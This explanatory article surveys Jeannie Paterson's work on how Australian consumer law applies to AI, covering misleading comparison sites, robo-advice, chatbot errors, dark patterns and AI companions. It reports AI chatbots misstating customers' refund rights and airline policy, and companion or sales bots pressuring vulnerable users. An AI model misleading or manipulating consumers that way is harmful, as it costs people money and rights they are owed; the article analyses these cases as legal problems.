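# Jeannie Paterson on AI regulation, consumer protection and Australian law

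## Paterson's career and the case for applying consumer law to AI

Jeannie Marie Paterson is a law professor at the University of Melbourne who works on consumer protection and the regulation of artificial intelligence. Consumer protection law governs what businesses may tell customers, what terms they may impose, and how good and safe their products must be. Australia's national consumer protection statute, the Australian Consumer Law (ACL), applies to every industry and technology. In much of her work, Paterson examines how far the ACL already covers AI and where it would have to change.

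### From contract law to AI

Paterson's background is in contract and consumer law. She wrote the widely used textbook *Principles of Contract Law* with Andrew Robertson and has published on consumer credit, according to her Melbourne Law School biography, *Professor Jeannie Paterson*. Her University of Melbourne staff profile, *Prof Jeannie Paterson*, lists two bachelor's degrees from the Australian National University, a doctorate from Monash University and, since 2020, a fellowship of the Australian Academy of Law. She prepared review reports for the royal commission into banking in 2017, and in 2019 for the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which handles disputes between customers and financial firms.

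ADM+S's *Prof Jeannie Paterson*, a profile from a national research centre on automated decision-making, groups her research into three themes: how moral norms and ethical standards relate to law, how the law protects consumers experiencing vulnerability, and how to design regulation for new technologies. Vulnerability matters as much to her argument about AI as regulatory design, the theme AI most obviously falls under. She was already studying vulnerability in 2017, when she held a research contract on better support for consumers with decision-making impairments.

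Paterson's Melbourne Law School biography lists citations of her scholarship by the High Court of Australia in 2019, 2022 and 2023 and by the Supreme Court of Canada in 2021. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, cited her in 2019, and the Australian Law Reform Commission did so in 2022 and 2023, according to the same biography. These citations are evidence of her standing as a lawyer, but the biography doesn't give their subjects, so they don't show that judges have adopted her views on AI. She also sits on the AI committee of Beyond Blue, a mental health organisation, and in 2024 she belonged to the temporary expert group that advised the federal government on mandatory guardrails for AI.

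The University of Melbourne set up the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE) in March 2020 (CAIDE, *Our Vision*), with Paterson and the computer scientist Tim Miller as co-directors. The university's launch announcement, *New centre to address AI and digital ethics*, listed law, engineering, arts and science as the contributing faculties. Melbourne Law School's later *From education to precision use, AI Centre eyes next five years* describes a collaboration founded by law and engineering, with arts, education and the health sciences as members. At the launch, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Paterson said, "It is not enough to talk about fairness and accountability in the abstract." One of the centre's first subjects to attract wide attention was the software that universities used to watch students sitting exams at home during lockdown.

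CAIDE does research, teaches, and trains lawyers, officials and community organisations. Its *2024 Annual Report* lists 26 peer-reviewed publications, 712 students and five policy forums on topics from copyright to AI-assisted fraud. The centre also secured funding for another five years. According to CAIDE's *People* page, Paterson is now its director, and the ethicist Simon Coghlan and the information systems researcher Marc Cheong are her deputies. She has described the next phase as a move "from the general to the precise", meaning specific responses to deepfakes and scams, and specific uses of AI in courts, mental health and education.

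Paterson also writes for general readers in the university's magazine, Pursuit, in The Conversation, and on the discussion site Open Forum. In a November 2018 piece for Open Forum, she argued that efforts to rid AI of discrimination were unlikely to succeed unless developers included the people whom society had historically excluded. In June 2022 she wrote about a Google engineer's claim that the company's chatbot, LaMDA, was sentient. Pursuit's list of her work, *Professor Jeannie Marie Paterson*, includes an article on the same dispute, which argued that AI's lack of transparency raised bigger questions than its supposed sentience. Another article on the list was about Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for raising debts against welfare recipients, and blamed the people and policies behind the algorithm as well as the algorithm. Much of her writing for general readers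 is not about AI, such as a February 2026 piece on the advertised discounts of the supermarket chain Coles.

### The main tools of the Australian Consumer Law

The ACL, a schedule to the Competition and Consumer Act 2010, combines broad standards of conduct with rules for particular practices. The Australian Treasury's discussion paper *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024) sets out the parts that matter most for AI.

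Section 18 bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. The test is the overall impression the conduct creates, and a promise, a prediction or silence can mislead as well as a false statement. Intention is irrelevant, so a business that acted honestly and reasonably still breaches the section if its conduct was misleading or likely to mislead.

Sections 20 to 22 prohibit unconscionable conduct, which means behaviour that goes against good conscience. Unfairness alone is not enough, which leaves a gap for sharp practice that is neither deceptive nor unconscionable. In October 2024 the federal government announced that it would fill this gap by prohibiting unfair trading.

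The rules on unfair contract terms cover standard form contracts, which customers accept or refuse without negotiating. A term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, goes beyond what the stronger party reasonably needs to protect its legitimate interests, and would cause detriment if enforced. An unfair term is void, and a court can impose substantial penalties on the business that used it.

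Consumer guarantees are promises that apply to a sale under the ACL regardless of the contract's terms. Goods must be of acceptable quality, which includes being safe, and must be fit for any purpose the buyer disclosed. A firm supplying services must use due care and skill. If the failure is major, the consumer can choose between remedies, including a refund. The guarantees also protect many business buyers, since most purchases under $100,000 are covered.

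Manufacturers must compensate people for loss or injury caused by goods that are less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The responsible minister can also order recalls, ban products and set mandatory safety standards.

These tools can operate together along a chain of firms. The final report of the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) gives the example of a small business paying $1,000 a month for an off-the-shelf customer service chatbot. If the chatbot misleads a customer, the business is liable even if it was not at fault, so the customer needs to deal only with the business. The business is itself a consumer of the chatbot and can seek a remedy from the supplier if the malfunction breached the guarantee of fitness for purpose.

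The ACCC enforces the ACL jointly with state and territory consumer agencies. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) enforces parallel provisions for financial products and services under a separate statute. Consumers can also claim damages themselves.

### Flexible law, serious risks and recalibration

In *Consumer protection law and AI*, a chapter of the *Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, Paterson and Maker (2024) argue that consumer law is probably flexible enough to adapt to AI, but that it still needs recalibrating and that a stronger response is justified where significant risk coincides with consumer vulnerability. This is Paterson's general position, and Paterson had argued parts of it alone for some years before the chapter.

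The case for the statute's flexibility rests on how legislators wrote it. In *Consumer rights and unwrapping the latest gadget*, a Pursuit article about internet-connected devices, Paterson (2018) explained that many ACL protections are "open textured principles" which can respond to changes in business practice and community values. What such a principle requires depends on the situation. For example, the guarantee of acceptable quality requires goods to be reasonably safe, and Paterson predicted that for a connected device "safe" would come to include reasonable protection against hacking and spyware, without any amendment to the Act. Similarly, the ban on misleading conduct can apply to a platform's promise to respect its users' privacy, and the platform cannot later dismiss that promise as sales talk.

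The Treasury reached much the same view in 2025. It found the ACL's principles "generally well adapted" to the consumer risks of AI, and reasoned that detailed rules would be clearer for a time but would leave gaps as markets changed. The finding carries some weight because most participants in the preceding public consultation agreed. However, the review left out the parallel provisions for financial services, so its finding does not cover robo-advice, which is financial advice produced by software.

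Flexibility also creates uncertainty, and the evidence on this point is less favourable to the case for applying consumer law to AI. In 2018 Paterson wrote that lawyers had work to do in understanding how the guarantees apply to devices sold as a bundle of goods and services. Seven years later the Australian Treasury called the same uncertainty a barrier to applying the ACL to new technology. Goods and services are mutually exclusive categories with different guarantees, and manufacturers are liable for safety defects only in goods. In a 2016 case against the games company Valve, the Federal Court held that software delivered online counts as goods, but some of the data bundled with it may not. Few buyers of an AI product could work out whether the law treats their purchase as goods or services.

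The second part of the argument concerns how much the law should require of businesses. Ordinary consumer law leaves them a fair amount of room to pursue their own interests; a seller has no general duty to volunteer every fact that a buyer would find useful. Paterson and Maker argue that requiring more is justified by the combination of significant risk and relevant vulnerability, and they find both in current and predicted uses of AI.

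The risks they have in mind include lost privacy, unlawful discrimination, hacking, and products that prove unreliable or unsafe, according to *Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, Lim and Morgan's introduction to the handbook. Businesses already use AI to target advertising at consumers, charge them different prices and automate decisions about services. They can also use the data that AI products collect to nudge people into choices that do them no good and are not really their own. Wong (2024), in a *Book Review* of the handbook for the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, notes the chapter's subtler worry that people who rely too heavily on AI products may lose some of their autonomy and that their relationships with other people may suffer.

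The point about nudging suggests that vulnerability need not be confined to groups such as the elderly or the very poor, because a firm that knows a lot about a customer's habits has an advantage over almost anyone. This widens the case for intervention, perhaps too far. If every user of a digital assistant is vulnerable in this sense, vulnerability no longer helps a court or regulator decide which uses need stricter treatment, and they have to decide mainly by how serious the risk is.

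Consumer law is already flexible, but it may still need recalibrating because its broad principles can cover new products without creating duties that the statute doesn't contain. Section 18 applies to an assistant that gives a user false information about a washing machine. It is much harder to apply to one that says nothing untrue but steers the user, over months, towards whatever pays its provider best. According to Lim and Morgan, the chapter raises two possible additions. The first is a fiduciary duty for some systems, such as digital assistants, which would require the provider to put the user's interests before its own, as a trustee or solicitor must. The second is a wider doctrine of undue influence, which lets a person undo a transaction if another party's influence prevented them from choosing freely. The reason for extending it is the potentially intimate relationship between people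 and their smart devices. Paterson and Maker offer both as possibilities, not finished proposals.

Paterson's own list of reforms in 2018 was more conventional. It drew on an ACCC inquiry into digital platforms and included stricter consent requirements for data collection, stronger privacy rights, penalties for unfair contract terms and a ban on unfair trading. The penalties have since become law. The government's plans after the Treasury review are more modest than either list. The Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), a ministerial statement, commits the government to consulting the states and territories on "a handful of minor changes". The changes the review had identified were mostly clarifications, such as who counts as the manufacturer of a digital product. The Treasury therefore supports Paterson and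 Maker's claim that the law can adapt, but its support does not extend to new duties of loyalty.

### The objection that consumer law acts too late

One objection is that most of this law, including the rights to refunds and damages, helps consumers only after a product has failed or they have lost money or been injured. Consumers must also notice the problem, which is hard when they have been charged more than anyone else or shown a recommendation that favours the seller.

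Proving a claim can also be difficult. To get a refund or repair, a consumer has to show only that the product malfunctioned, not why. To get compensation through a court or tribunal, they must prove that the malfunction caused their loss. The Australian Treasury accepted that this could be very difficult because some AI systems are opaque, particularly as the technical information may be a trade secret. The European Commission had proposed in 2022 that courts presume the causal link in certain AI cases. The Treasury found insufficient evidence that Australia needed such a presumption, and left the wider question of consumers' evidentiary burdens outside its review.

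Consumers struggle to resolve problems even with ordinary products. In a 2023 national survey that the Treasury cites, fewer than half of those who had recently had a problem and acted on it were happy with the outcome. Of that group, 31 per cent still had no resolution, and a third of the rest were dissatisfied with the one they got.

Consumer law can prevent some harm. Penalties give firms a reason to test their systems before release, and a court can issue an injunction against conduct that a business only proposes. The minister can order a recall before anyone is hurt. But the Treasury regards compulsory recalls as resource-intensive and likely to suit only the most serious cases. No Australian recall had yet been based on a risk of psychological injury, which some participants in the Treasury's review associated with companion chatbots.

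Mandatory safety standards come closest to answering the objection, because they can prescribe a product's design and the tests it must pass before sale. But they apply only to consumer goods and a narrow class of related services, such as installation, repair and delivery, so they do not cover AI supplied purely as a service. Some participants in the review wanted standards for AI products, and some wanted Parliament to extend the regime to more services. Most opposed new AI standards for now. The Treasury found no evidence to support making one yet, and treated extending the regime to more services as outside its remit.

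## AI tools that mislead: comparison sites, robo-advice and chatbots

Consumers can complain about a misleading statement only if they realise it was misleading. Paterson's article *Misleading AI* (2023), in the *Loyola Consumer Law Review*, examines this problem in digital tools that help people decide what to buy, such as comparison sites, recommender systems, voice assistants and chatbots. These tools can mislead people about the tools' own capacity, efficacy and identity. For example, a firm might advertise a budgeting app as AI when it runs on a few simple rules, exaggerate how much the app saves its users, or let customers believe that a chatbot is a member of staff.

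Broad bans on misleading conduct already cover these tools in principle, but Paterson argues that a breach may be hard to prove in practice because the tools are opaque and adaptive, personalise their output, and operate at scale.

### How a breach stays hidden

When a comparison site is opaque, a shopper who sees a "recommended" fridge can't tell whether the site put it first because it suits the shopper or because the manufacturer paid. Paterson, Miller and Lyons (2023), in *Demystifying Consumer-Facing Fintech*, a chapter of *Money, Power, and AI*, observe that even simple financial tools are highly opaque, for commercial reasons if not technical ones.

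Because the tools adapt, the version that misled a customer in March may no longer exist when a regulator tests the product in September. The firm may not have noticed the change either. *Contentious AI*, by the law firm MinterEllison, points out that a product can stop matching its advertising because the system evolved and nobody updated the marketing.

If everyone sees the same misleading advertisement, one sceptical reader can expose it, but a customer who receives a personalised recommendation has nothing to check it against. Paterson and her co-authors add that it is hard to tell whether a bad result is due to bad luck, a systematic error or a failure of legal duty.

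A small error repeated across a million transactions can cost consumers a great deal in total without giving any one of them a reason to sue, even if having more customers makes it more likely that someone will notice. The number of transactions also makes it impractical to review every one.

### What transparency could add

Paterson considers whether consumer law could borrow from frameworks for ethical AI, which are mostly voluntary and stress transparency and explanation. Her chapter with Miller and Lyons shows what this might involve for financial tools. Firms would tell consumers what kind of technology produces the advice, how personalised it really is, and what it leaves out. They would also explain individual recommendations, though not by providing the computer code. An explanation might list the most influential factors and their weights, or give a counterfactual, which identifies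 a change that would have altered the result. On a hotel comparison site, a counterfactual could show whether the top offer would have stayed on top if the booking site had paid a lower fee.

Many consumer lawyers would be sceptical, because disclosure has a poor record. Behavioural psychology research has found that people rely on rules of thumb and don't make better decisions when given more information. Paterson and colleagues accept this, but reply that regulators, who do much to protect consumers, can use information that consumers would ignore. They therefore suggest tailoring explanations to the recipient and giving regulators more technical detail.

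This answers the behavioural objection well, but it depends on regulators having the staff and legal powers to test what firms tell them. An explanation written by the firm under suspicion is only a starting point for an investigation. Paterson's article therefore treats the regulator's role as part of what makes transparency effective.

### Trivago's hotel rankings

The ACCC's case against Trivago, a hotel comparison site, involved a hidden ranking of this kind. Trivago advertised on television that viewers could easily find the ideal hotel for the best price. On the site, it highlighted one offer for each hotel in green and put others under a "More deals" heading. According to the ACCC's *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates*, the ranking algorithm gave significant weight to the cost-per-click fee, which a booking site pays Trivago when a user clicks its offer. As a result, the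 highlighted offer was often not the cheapest. Some cheaper offers did not appear even under "More deals", because Trivago listed them only if the fee met a threshold, as Consumer NZ's *Trivago's price tactics breach fair trading laws* explains.

In January 2020 the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled consumers since at least December 2016 by representing that its site would quickly and easily identify the cheapest rates, and that its price comparisons were also misleading. The Full Federal Court dismissed Trivago's appeal. According to the ACCC's *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*, the trial judge found that Trivago had not sufficiently disclosed how its algorithm worked. The Federal Court later ordered penalties of $44.7 million, which was about 8 per cent of Trivago's 2021 revenue according to Information Age's *Trivago fined $44.7m for highly misleading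 pricing*.

Trivago broke the law because its ranking did not match what it had told consumers. The court did not hold that a comparison site may never rank offers by what it earns from them, so clear disclosure might have prevented the breach. This supports Paterson's interest in transparency. The case was also easier to prove than many AI cases will be, because Trivago broadcast its claims to everyone and anyone can compare two prices. Only the algorithm was hidden, and exposing it still took an extensive ACCC investigation. A chatbot's claims may differ from one customer to the next, so an investigator would first have to find out what it said.

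### Robo-advice and the duties of a financial adviser

A robo-adviser usually starts with a questionnaire about the customer's goals and appetite for risk. Software turns the answers into an investor profile and matches it with one of the firm's portfolios. Many services then manage the investment for a fee. When Paterson, Miller and Lyons surveyed these products in 2023, most relied on rules written by people, not on machine learning. The common description of robo-advice as "trading with AI" therefore risked misleading consumers about what it could do.

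Human financial advisers owe overlapping duties to take reasonable care, give advice that suits the client, act in the client's best interests and manage conflicts of interest. They may also owe fiduciary duties of loyalty. Regulators in Australia and elsewhere have said the existing rules also apply to robo-advice, but some of the duties fit software better than others.

The duty to manage conflicts of interest applies fairly easily to robo-advice. The software's owner can write a preference for high-commission products into its rules, even though the software itself earns no commission. The suitability requirement is harder to apply because robo-advisers tend to sort customers into categories, and it is uncertain whether advice designed for a category satisfies a legal requirement to suit the individual.

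The duty of reasonable care raises a different problem, because nobody exercises judgement when a robo-adviser gives advice. Paterson (2023), in *Making Robo-Advisers Careful?*, considers how courts should interpret the duty. According to the abstract of a talk she gave at CUHK Law in Hong Kong, she draws on algorithmic auditing and explainability to work out what care requires. This suggests that a court should look for carelessness in how the firm designed, tested and monitored the software. The abstract also raises the question of how far a firm can use its contract terms to narrow the duty, which matters because a customer might agree to very limited advice without realising it.

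Regulators expect firms to have a person who understands the algorithm and can review its advice. Paterson and her co-authors doubt that this is enough. The reviewer may check only whether the advice complies with ordinary advice rules and miss problems caused by automation, such as a tool that treats time off for raising children as unstable employment. The reviewer also adds little if the tool's design prevents them from questioning or controlling it. Paterson and her co-authors want firms to review the data and outputs systematically, and suggest that ombudsmen and regulators could look for errors across the whole system instead of reopening each customer's case.

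Budgeting apps typically fall outside the financial advice rules. General consumer law still prohibits misleading claims about them and requires their providers to use due care and skill. But many apps are free and earn money from advertising, referral commissions or data, and their providers do not have a financial adviser's duty to put the customer's interests first.

Paterson does not conclude that robo-advice needs its own statute. Professional Planner's *Law reform will struggle to keep place with robo-advice development* (2023) reports her warning that rules aimed at a particular technology may be out of date almost as soon as Parliament passes them. The chapter's description of the market illustrates the risk, since it already anticipates that generative AI will change how these tools work.

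### A chatbot misstates a refund right

Suppose a customer's $1,200 dishwasher fails after 18 months and is not worth repairing. The manufacturer's one-year warranty has expired, and when the customer asks for a refund, the retailer's chatbot replies that none is available for that reason. If a dishwasher at that price should last much longer, the reply is wrong, because the guarantee of acceptable quality does not end with the manufacturer's warranty and this failure is serious enough for a refund.

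Section 18 applies to conduct "in trade or commerce", which plainly includes a retailer's answer to a complaint about its goods. The conduct is probably the retailer's, because a chatbot is not a legal person and the retailer chose to put it on the site to deal with customers. The retailer might rely on *Google v ACCC* (2013), in which the High Court held that Google had not itself made the misleading claims in advertisements on its search page, because users would understand that the advertisers had written them. That argument would probably fail, because customers would reasonably take answers about refunds on the retailer's own site to be the retailer's answers.

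A court would then ask whether the reply was likely to mislead. Judges assess public advertising by its effect on ordinary or reasonable members of the audience, but in a private exchange they look more closely at the particular customer, including what the customer asked and already knew. A buyer with no legal training has little reason to know that a guarantee can outlast a warranty, so the reply probably breaches the section. It doesn't matter that the reply was a hallucination (a false statement that a generative AI system presents as fact), because intention is irrelevant.

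The retailer may point to a disclaimer. Woolworths, for instance, warns users that its assistant, Olive, may make mistakes. Olive attracted attention in early 2026 when it started talking to shoppers about its "mother", as Uri Gal discussed in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026). Courts treat a disclaimer as one part of the overall conduct, and it protects a business only if it corrects the false impression. A customer who reads a general warning still doesn't know that a particular answer is wrong, or what the right answer is. A prominent notice beside each answer about refunds, with a link to accurate information, would be more likely to correct the impression. No notice can remove the refund right itself, as a ministerial statement published by the Australian Treasury (2025) reminded shoppers.

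The customer can therefore still claim the refund. If the customer has paid a technician $250 because of the chatbot's answer, they can also claim that loss under the ACL. The ACCC could seek an injunction. Section 18 carries no financial penalty, but a court can penalise a business for breaching section 29, which prohibits false statements about consumer guarantees.

A different problem arises when a chatbot promises too much, such as a refund for a change of mind. Section 18 does not entitle the customer to that refund, and the customer must show a loss from relying on the offer. The position was roughly the same in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal awarded him about C$650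 plus interest and fees.

Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, he had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it negligently made an inaccurate representation, and that he suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a "remarkable submission". The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the airline's website against another. The decision does not bind Australian courts, but an Australian claimant would find it easier in one respect, because section 18 does not require proof of negligence.

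Inside Retail's *Why retailers can't escape responsibility for AI chatbots* (2026) also concludes that Australian retailers are responsible for their chatbots. It reports that most still use simple menu-based bots, while Woolworths, Kmart and Bunnings have begun to introduce generative ones. Finding a chatbot's errors is harder than deciding who is responsible for them. *Chatbots on the front line*, by another law firm, Lander & Rogers, notes that the substance of customer service conversations can be difficult to capture and monitor.

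### Legal answers that vary with place

People also put legal questions to general-purpose chatbots. In April 2026 Western Australia's consumer regulator described a customer who had dropped a phone into the ocean and got incorrect advice from an AI tool that they had a right to a replacement (one of several recent cases in Consumer Protection WA's *How reliable is AI when it comes to consumer law?* (2026)). Suing the developer under section 18 would be harder than suing the retailer in the dishwasher example, because the developer is not describing its own refund obligations and a court might give more weight to its warning that answers can be wrong.

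In *Place Matters* (2025), Curran, Sporne, Paterson and a fourth author tested whether the quality of such answers depends on where the user lives. They took 100 legal problems from an advice forum on Reddit, split equally among housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. After removing references to any particular place, they asked three models to solve each problem under the law of Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Each model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. The researchers ran every query ten times and kept the most common response. Two lawyers then looked up the cited provisions and checked the summaries.

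The table gives the share of responses containing any hallucination, from a slightly wrong subsection number to a summary unrelated to the law.

| Model (late 2024) | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 57% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 49% | 63% |
| All three | 45% | 55% | 61% |

The gap is wider for major hallucinations alone, at 24 per cent for Los Angeles, 37 per cent for London and 46 per cent for Sydney. The models almost never invented a whole statute. They usually cited a real one but got the provision or its contents wrong, which a layperson would find harder to spot. In one Sydney example about a defendant who flees before trial, a model cited a real section as giving the power to issue an arrest warrant, but that section is about offenders challenging the information behind a parole decision.

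Gemini's overall hallucination rate of 53 per cent is misleadingly low, because in a quarter of cases it replied that no written law applied, and the researchers counted these replies as free of hallucination. Without them, its rate rises to 71 per cent, while the rates for the other two models barely change.

The authors did not test the cause, but they suspect that models learn less about smaller jurisdictions because less is written about them online. The Sydney results are consistent with this. Hallucinations appeared in 39 per cent of responses citing the national Fair Work Act and in all 32 responses citing the New South Wales tenancy statute. *Large Legal Fictions*, an earlier paper by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), reported a similar pattern within the United States, with better results for influential federal appeal courts, such as those covering California and New York, than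 for courts in the centre of the country.

These rates describe models that are now two years old, so they are not a reliable estimate of how often current systems err. None of the four categories was consumer law. The more lasting lesson is that a developer's test results from California may be a poor guide to a product's accuracy in New South Wales. The study also found that responses a model repeated more consistently across the ten runs were much less likely to contain hallucinations, so a provider could treat disagreement between runs as a warning.

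### Generative AI in legal practice

Lawyers use the same technology with more safeguards. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Small Value Consumer Claims* (Tan, Paterson and Webb, 2025) cites Thomson Reuters surveys on its uptake. In July 2023, 15 per cent of Australian firms were using generative AI, and by October 2024, 40 per cent of lawyers in private practice said their firms were experimenting with it. Lawyers use it to summarise documents, draft correspondence and suggest arguments, but they remain professionally responsible for the result. Large firms can buy specialist products or build their own. Small firms and community legal centres mostly have to use general tools such as ChatGPT, so the technology may do little for clients who already struggle to afford a lawyer.

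Courts have generally allowed lawyers and litigants to use generative AI within limits. The Supreme Court of New South Wales, for example, has said that people should not use it to prepare affidavits or witness statements, which should contain a witness's own evidence. Some judges have tried the tools themselves. In a 2024 American insurance case, Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of a disputed term. Paterson and Andrew Lim examined this use of AI in place of dictionaries in a Pursuit article listed on CAIDE's *AI, Law and Legal Institutions* page. Paterson also leads the research team behind CAIDE's *Generative AI in the Law Snapshot* (2026), a regularly updated guide produced with the Law Institute of Victoria.

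Tan and colleagues warn that what works for lawyers may not work for consumers with small claims. A lawyer can check a draft, but a consumer may not know what claim they have, let alone whether a chatbot has described it correctly. Tan and colleagues think retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant documents and writes its answer from them, may improve accuracy, but they are unsure that it can make up for how little consumers know about their own disputes. A system that retrieves the right statute can still give bad advice if the user leaves out a fact they didn't know was important.

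An older alternative is a rules-based chatbot, which asks set questions and gives answers that people have written in advance. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided Moffatt's case, uses one to guide people before a human decides their dispute. A rules-based chatbot is less flexible than generative AI, but it cannot make up a legal rule. Tan (2026), in *Complaints about online platforms often go nowhere*, explains that this matters so much in small claims because a consumer who is wrongly told they have no case gives up, and nobody discovers the mistake.

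## AI used to manipulate or defraud consumers

Section 18 works best when an identifiable business makes a false claim. It is less useful when a business steers customers without deceiving them, or when the deceiver is a criminal nobody can find. AI makes both problems worse, because businesses can use it to work out which kind of pressure each customer will give in to, and criminals can use it to make convincing fake videos of celebrities recommending investments.

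### A subscription that is hard to cancel

A dark pattern is an interface designed to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. *Submission to UTP* (Paterson, Ananthapadmanaban and Twomey, 2024), a response to a Treasury consultation on unfair trading practices, describes the steps for cancelling a membership of Audible, Amazon's audiobook service. The first screen gave "switch membership" more prominence than "cancel membership". The next screens promoted pausing the membership and listed the benefits the customer would lose, with the button to continue cancelling at the bottom. Audible then offered discounted plans, including a cheap one it had not offered at sign-up. After a feedback survey, the customer reached a page where one click would restart the subscription.

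False statements are hard to find in this process, because the customer will lose the benefits and the cancel button does exist. A regulator could argue that the screens as a whole create a misleading impression, but a customer who keeps scrolling can eventually cancel.

Unconscionable conduct is even harder to prove. In *ASIC v Kobelt* (2019), the High Court considered a storekeeper in remote South Australia who gave Aboriginal customers credit, kept their debit cards and PINs, and withdrew their income when it arrived. Four of the seven judges held that this was not unconscionable, so a few tedious screens are unlikely to meet the standard. Paterson and Brody had already asked, in *"Safety Net" Consumer Protection* (2014), what kind of legislation could deal with firms whose business models prey on vulnerable consumers.

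Kayleen Manwaring, a legal academic at the University of New South Wales who studies digital manipulation, described the same gap in an interview with Adams in *Neural Notes*. She thought the law was probably adequate for chatbots that give false information, but she was concerned about chatbots that use "doom and gloom" to push vulnerable people into buying things they don't need. AI makes it cheaper to tailor that pressure to a person's mental health or history of addiction. Such tailored pressure would be harder to investigate than Audible's cancellation process, which Paterson and her co-authors could document with screenshots.

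### What the unfair trading prohibition adds

Parliament passed the Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill on 2 July 2026 without amendment, according to Mallesons' *New ACL obligations* (2026). The new rules start on 1 July 2027, and until then only the older prohibitions apply.

The new section 28B prohibits a business from manipulating a consumer, or unreasonably distorting the environment in which the consumer makes a decision, if this causes or is likely to cause detriment. According to the explanatory memorandum, quoted in the Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), manipulation may exploit common cognitive biases and need not be dishonest. Detriment includes wasted time and frustration as well as lost money. A customer who gives up on cancelling and pays for another month has suffered detriment,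 and one who manages to cancel after 20 minutes may have too.

The Act also covers subscriptions. Suppliers must disclose key terms, send notices at set points such as before a free trial ends, and make every method of cancelling easy to find and straightforward, with no unnecessary steps. Audible's process would probably fail the cancellation requirement even without section 28B. The general ban matters more for practices that no specific rule covers, such as a sales chatbot that frightens anxious customers into buying a home security system. The maximum penalty for a company is at least $100 million.

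Paterson and her co-authors had asked for a simpler test, a ban on conduct that "materially distorts" the economic decisions or behaviour of the consumers it is aimed at. They objected to requiring detriment because the distortion is itself the harm, and because several firms' dark patterns can together cause a serious problem even if none does much damage alone. They thought "unreasonably distorts" made little sense, since distortion is unreasonable by definition, and that "manipulates" could catch advertising that was merely clever.

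They also opposed judging conduct by its effect on an "average consumer", as European Union law does, because courts have taken this to mean someone reasonably well informed and careful. They did not want a separate category of vulnerable consumers defined by traits such as age, because almost anyone can become vulnerable for a time through grief, poor mental health or the design of an interface, particularly a personalised one.

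Parliament accepted only some of this. Section 28B keeps manipulation and detriment, and still requires distortion to be unreasonable. But it drops the Treasury's proposed requirement that the detriment be "material", and refers simply to "the consumer".

A firm's own data may be the best evidence of a breach. Paterson and her co-authors discuss Epic Games, whose game Fortnite let players buy items with a single press but made them hold down a button and then confirm to cancel. When Epic moved the cancel option to the foot of the screen in smaller type, the rate of reversed purchases fell by 35 per cent. A regulator with those figures would not need testimony from a player who remembered being confused. The same approach could work for a personalised AI system, provided the firm keeps records of the tactics the system used on each customer.

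The Act does not expressly restrict personalised pricing. Charging one customer more because of their browsing history will be unlawful only if it is misleading or meets the general test. The general ban does not protect businesses, although the government was consulting in July 2026 on whether it should (Gupta, 2026, *Subscription traps and hidden fees will be banned in Australia*).

### Whether the prohibition is too vague

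The Australian Industry Group, which represents employers, supported the Bill's aim but argued that its breadth created "legal and operational uncertainty". A retailer may not know in advance whether a countdown timer or a redesigned checkout counts as manipulation, especially when wasted time is enough to count as detriment. A committee of the Law Council of Australia doubted that there was a gap in the existing law, noting that the ACCC had already won cases over hidden fees and prosecuted subscription practices. It also argued that breaching a general ban should not attract financial penalties, just as breaching section 18 does not. This would have reduced the risk of punishing firms that misjudged what the ban covered, but Parliament did not adopt it.

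Even if the law has a gap, a general standard is justified only if judges can apply it properly. Felstead (2022) treats the courts' ability to assess unfairness as a separate condition for reform. Courts already apply broad words such as "misleading" and "unconscionable", but they have decades of decisions to guide them. Paterson and her co-authors chose "materially distorts" partly because it matches European and British legislation, which would let Australian judges draw on overseas cases. The Allens Hub's *Protecting consumers from unfair trading practices* (2023), a submission from a UNSW research centre, also favoured the European test. Because Parliament used different words, the objection that the standard is too vague is stronger against the Act than against Paterson's proposal.

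Consumer groups, by contrast, called the draft subscription rules "convoluted and full of loopholes" in a submission published by the Financial Rights Legal Centre (2026). They also wanted a plain statement that businesses must not engage in unfair practices. The government simplified the subscription rules before introducing the Bill, but moved much of the detail into regulations. The Act requires a review within two years of its commencement.

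### Undue influence by AI assistants and companions

An AI companion may influence someone who would ignore an ordinary sales pitch, because the person has come to trust the companion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) acknowledges possible benefits, including better emotional well-being, but warns that a companion's ability to adapt to a user's personality may give it more influence over what the user does.

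In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) examine this concern through the equitable doctrine of undue influence. A claimant can prove that another party's influence prevented a free choice, or rely on a presumption that it did. The presumption arises when one person places trust in another, as a client does in a solicitor, and then enters a transaction that ordinary motives don't readily explain. The stronger party must then show that the decision was free, for instance because the weaker party had independent advice.

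Suppose a recently widowed man talks to a companion app every evening for a year. The app suggests that he buy a $3,000 lifetime membership, and he does, although he can barely afford it. If a trusted human adviser had persuaded him to pay, he might be able to recover the money.

Paterson and Bant point out that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans. AI is not sentient, and AI assistants and companions pursue purposes set by humans without understanding them. The app in the example doesn't know that the man depends on it, and it has no will to impose on him.

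The same point could also help the claimant, because the company chose the app's purpose and received the money. A court could treat the app as the company's means of influencing him. Undue influence is mainly about whether the claimant chose freely, so the app's lack of understanding need not defeat the claim. The harder question may be whether a company that has communicated with the man only through software is in a relationship of trust with him.

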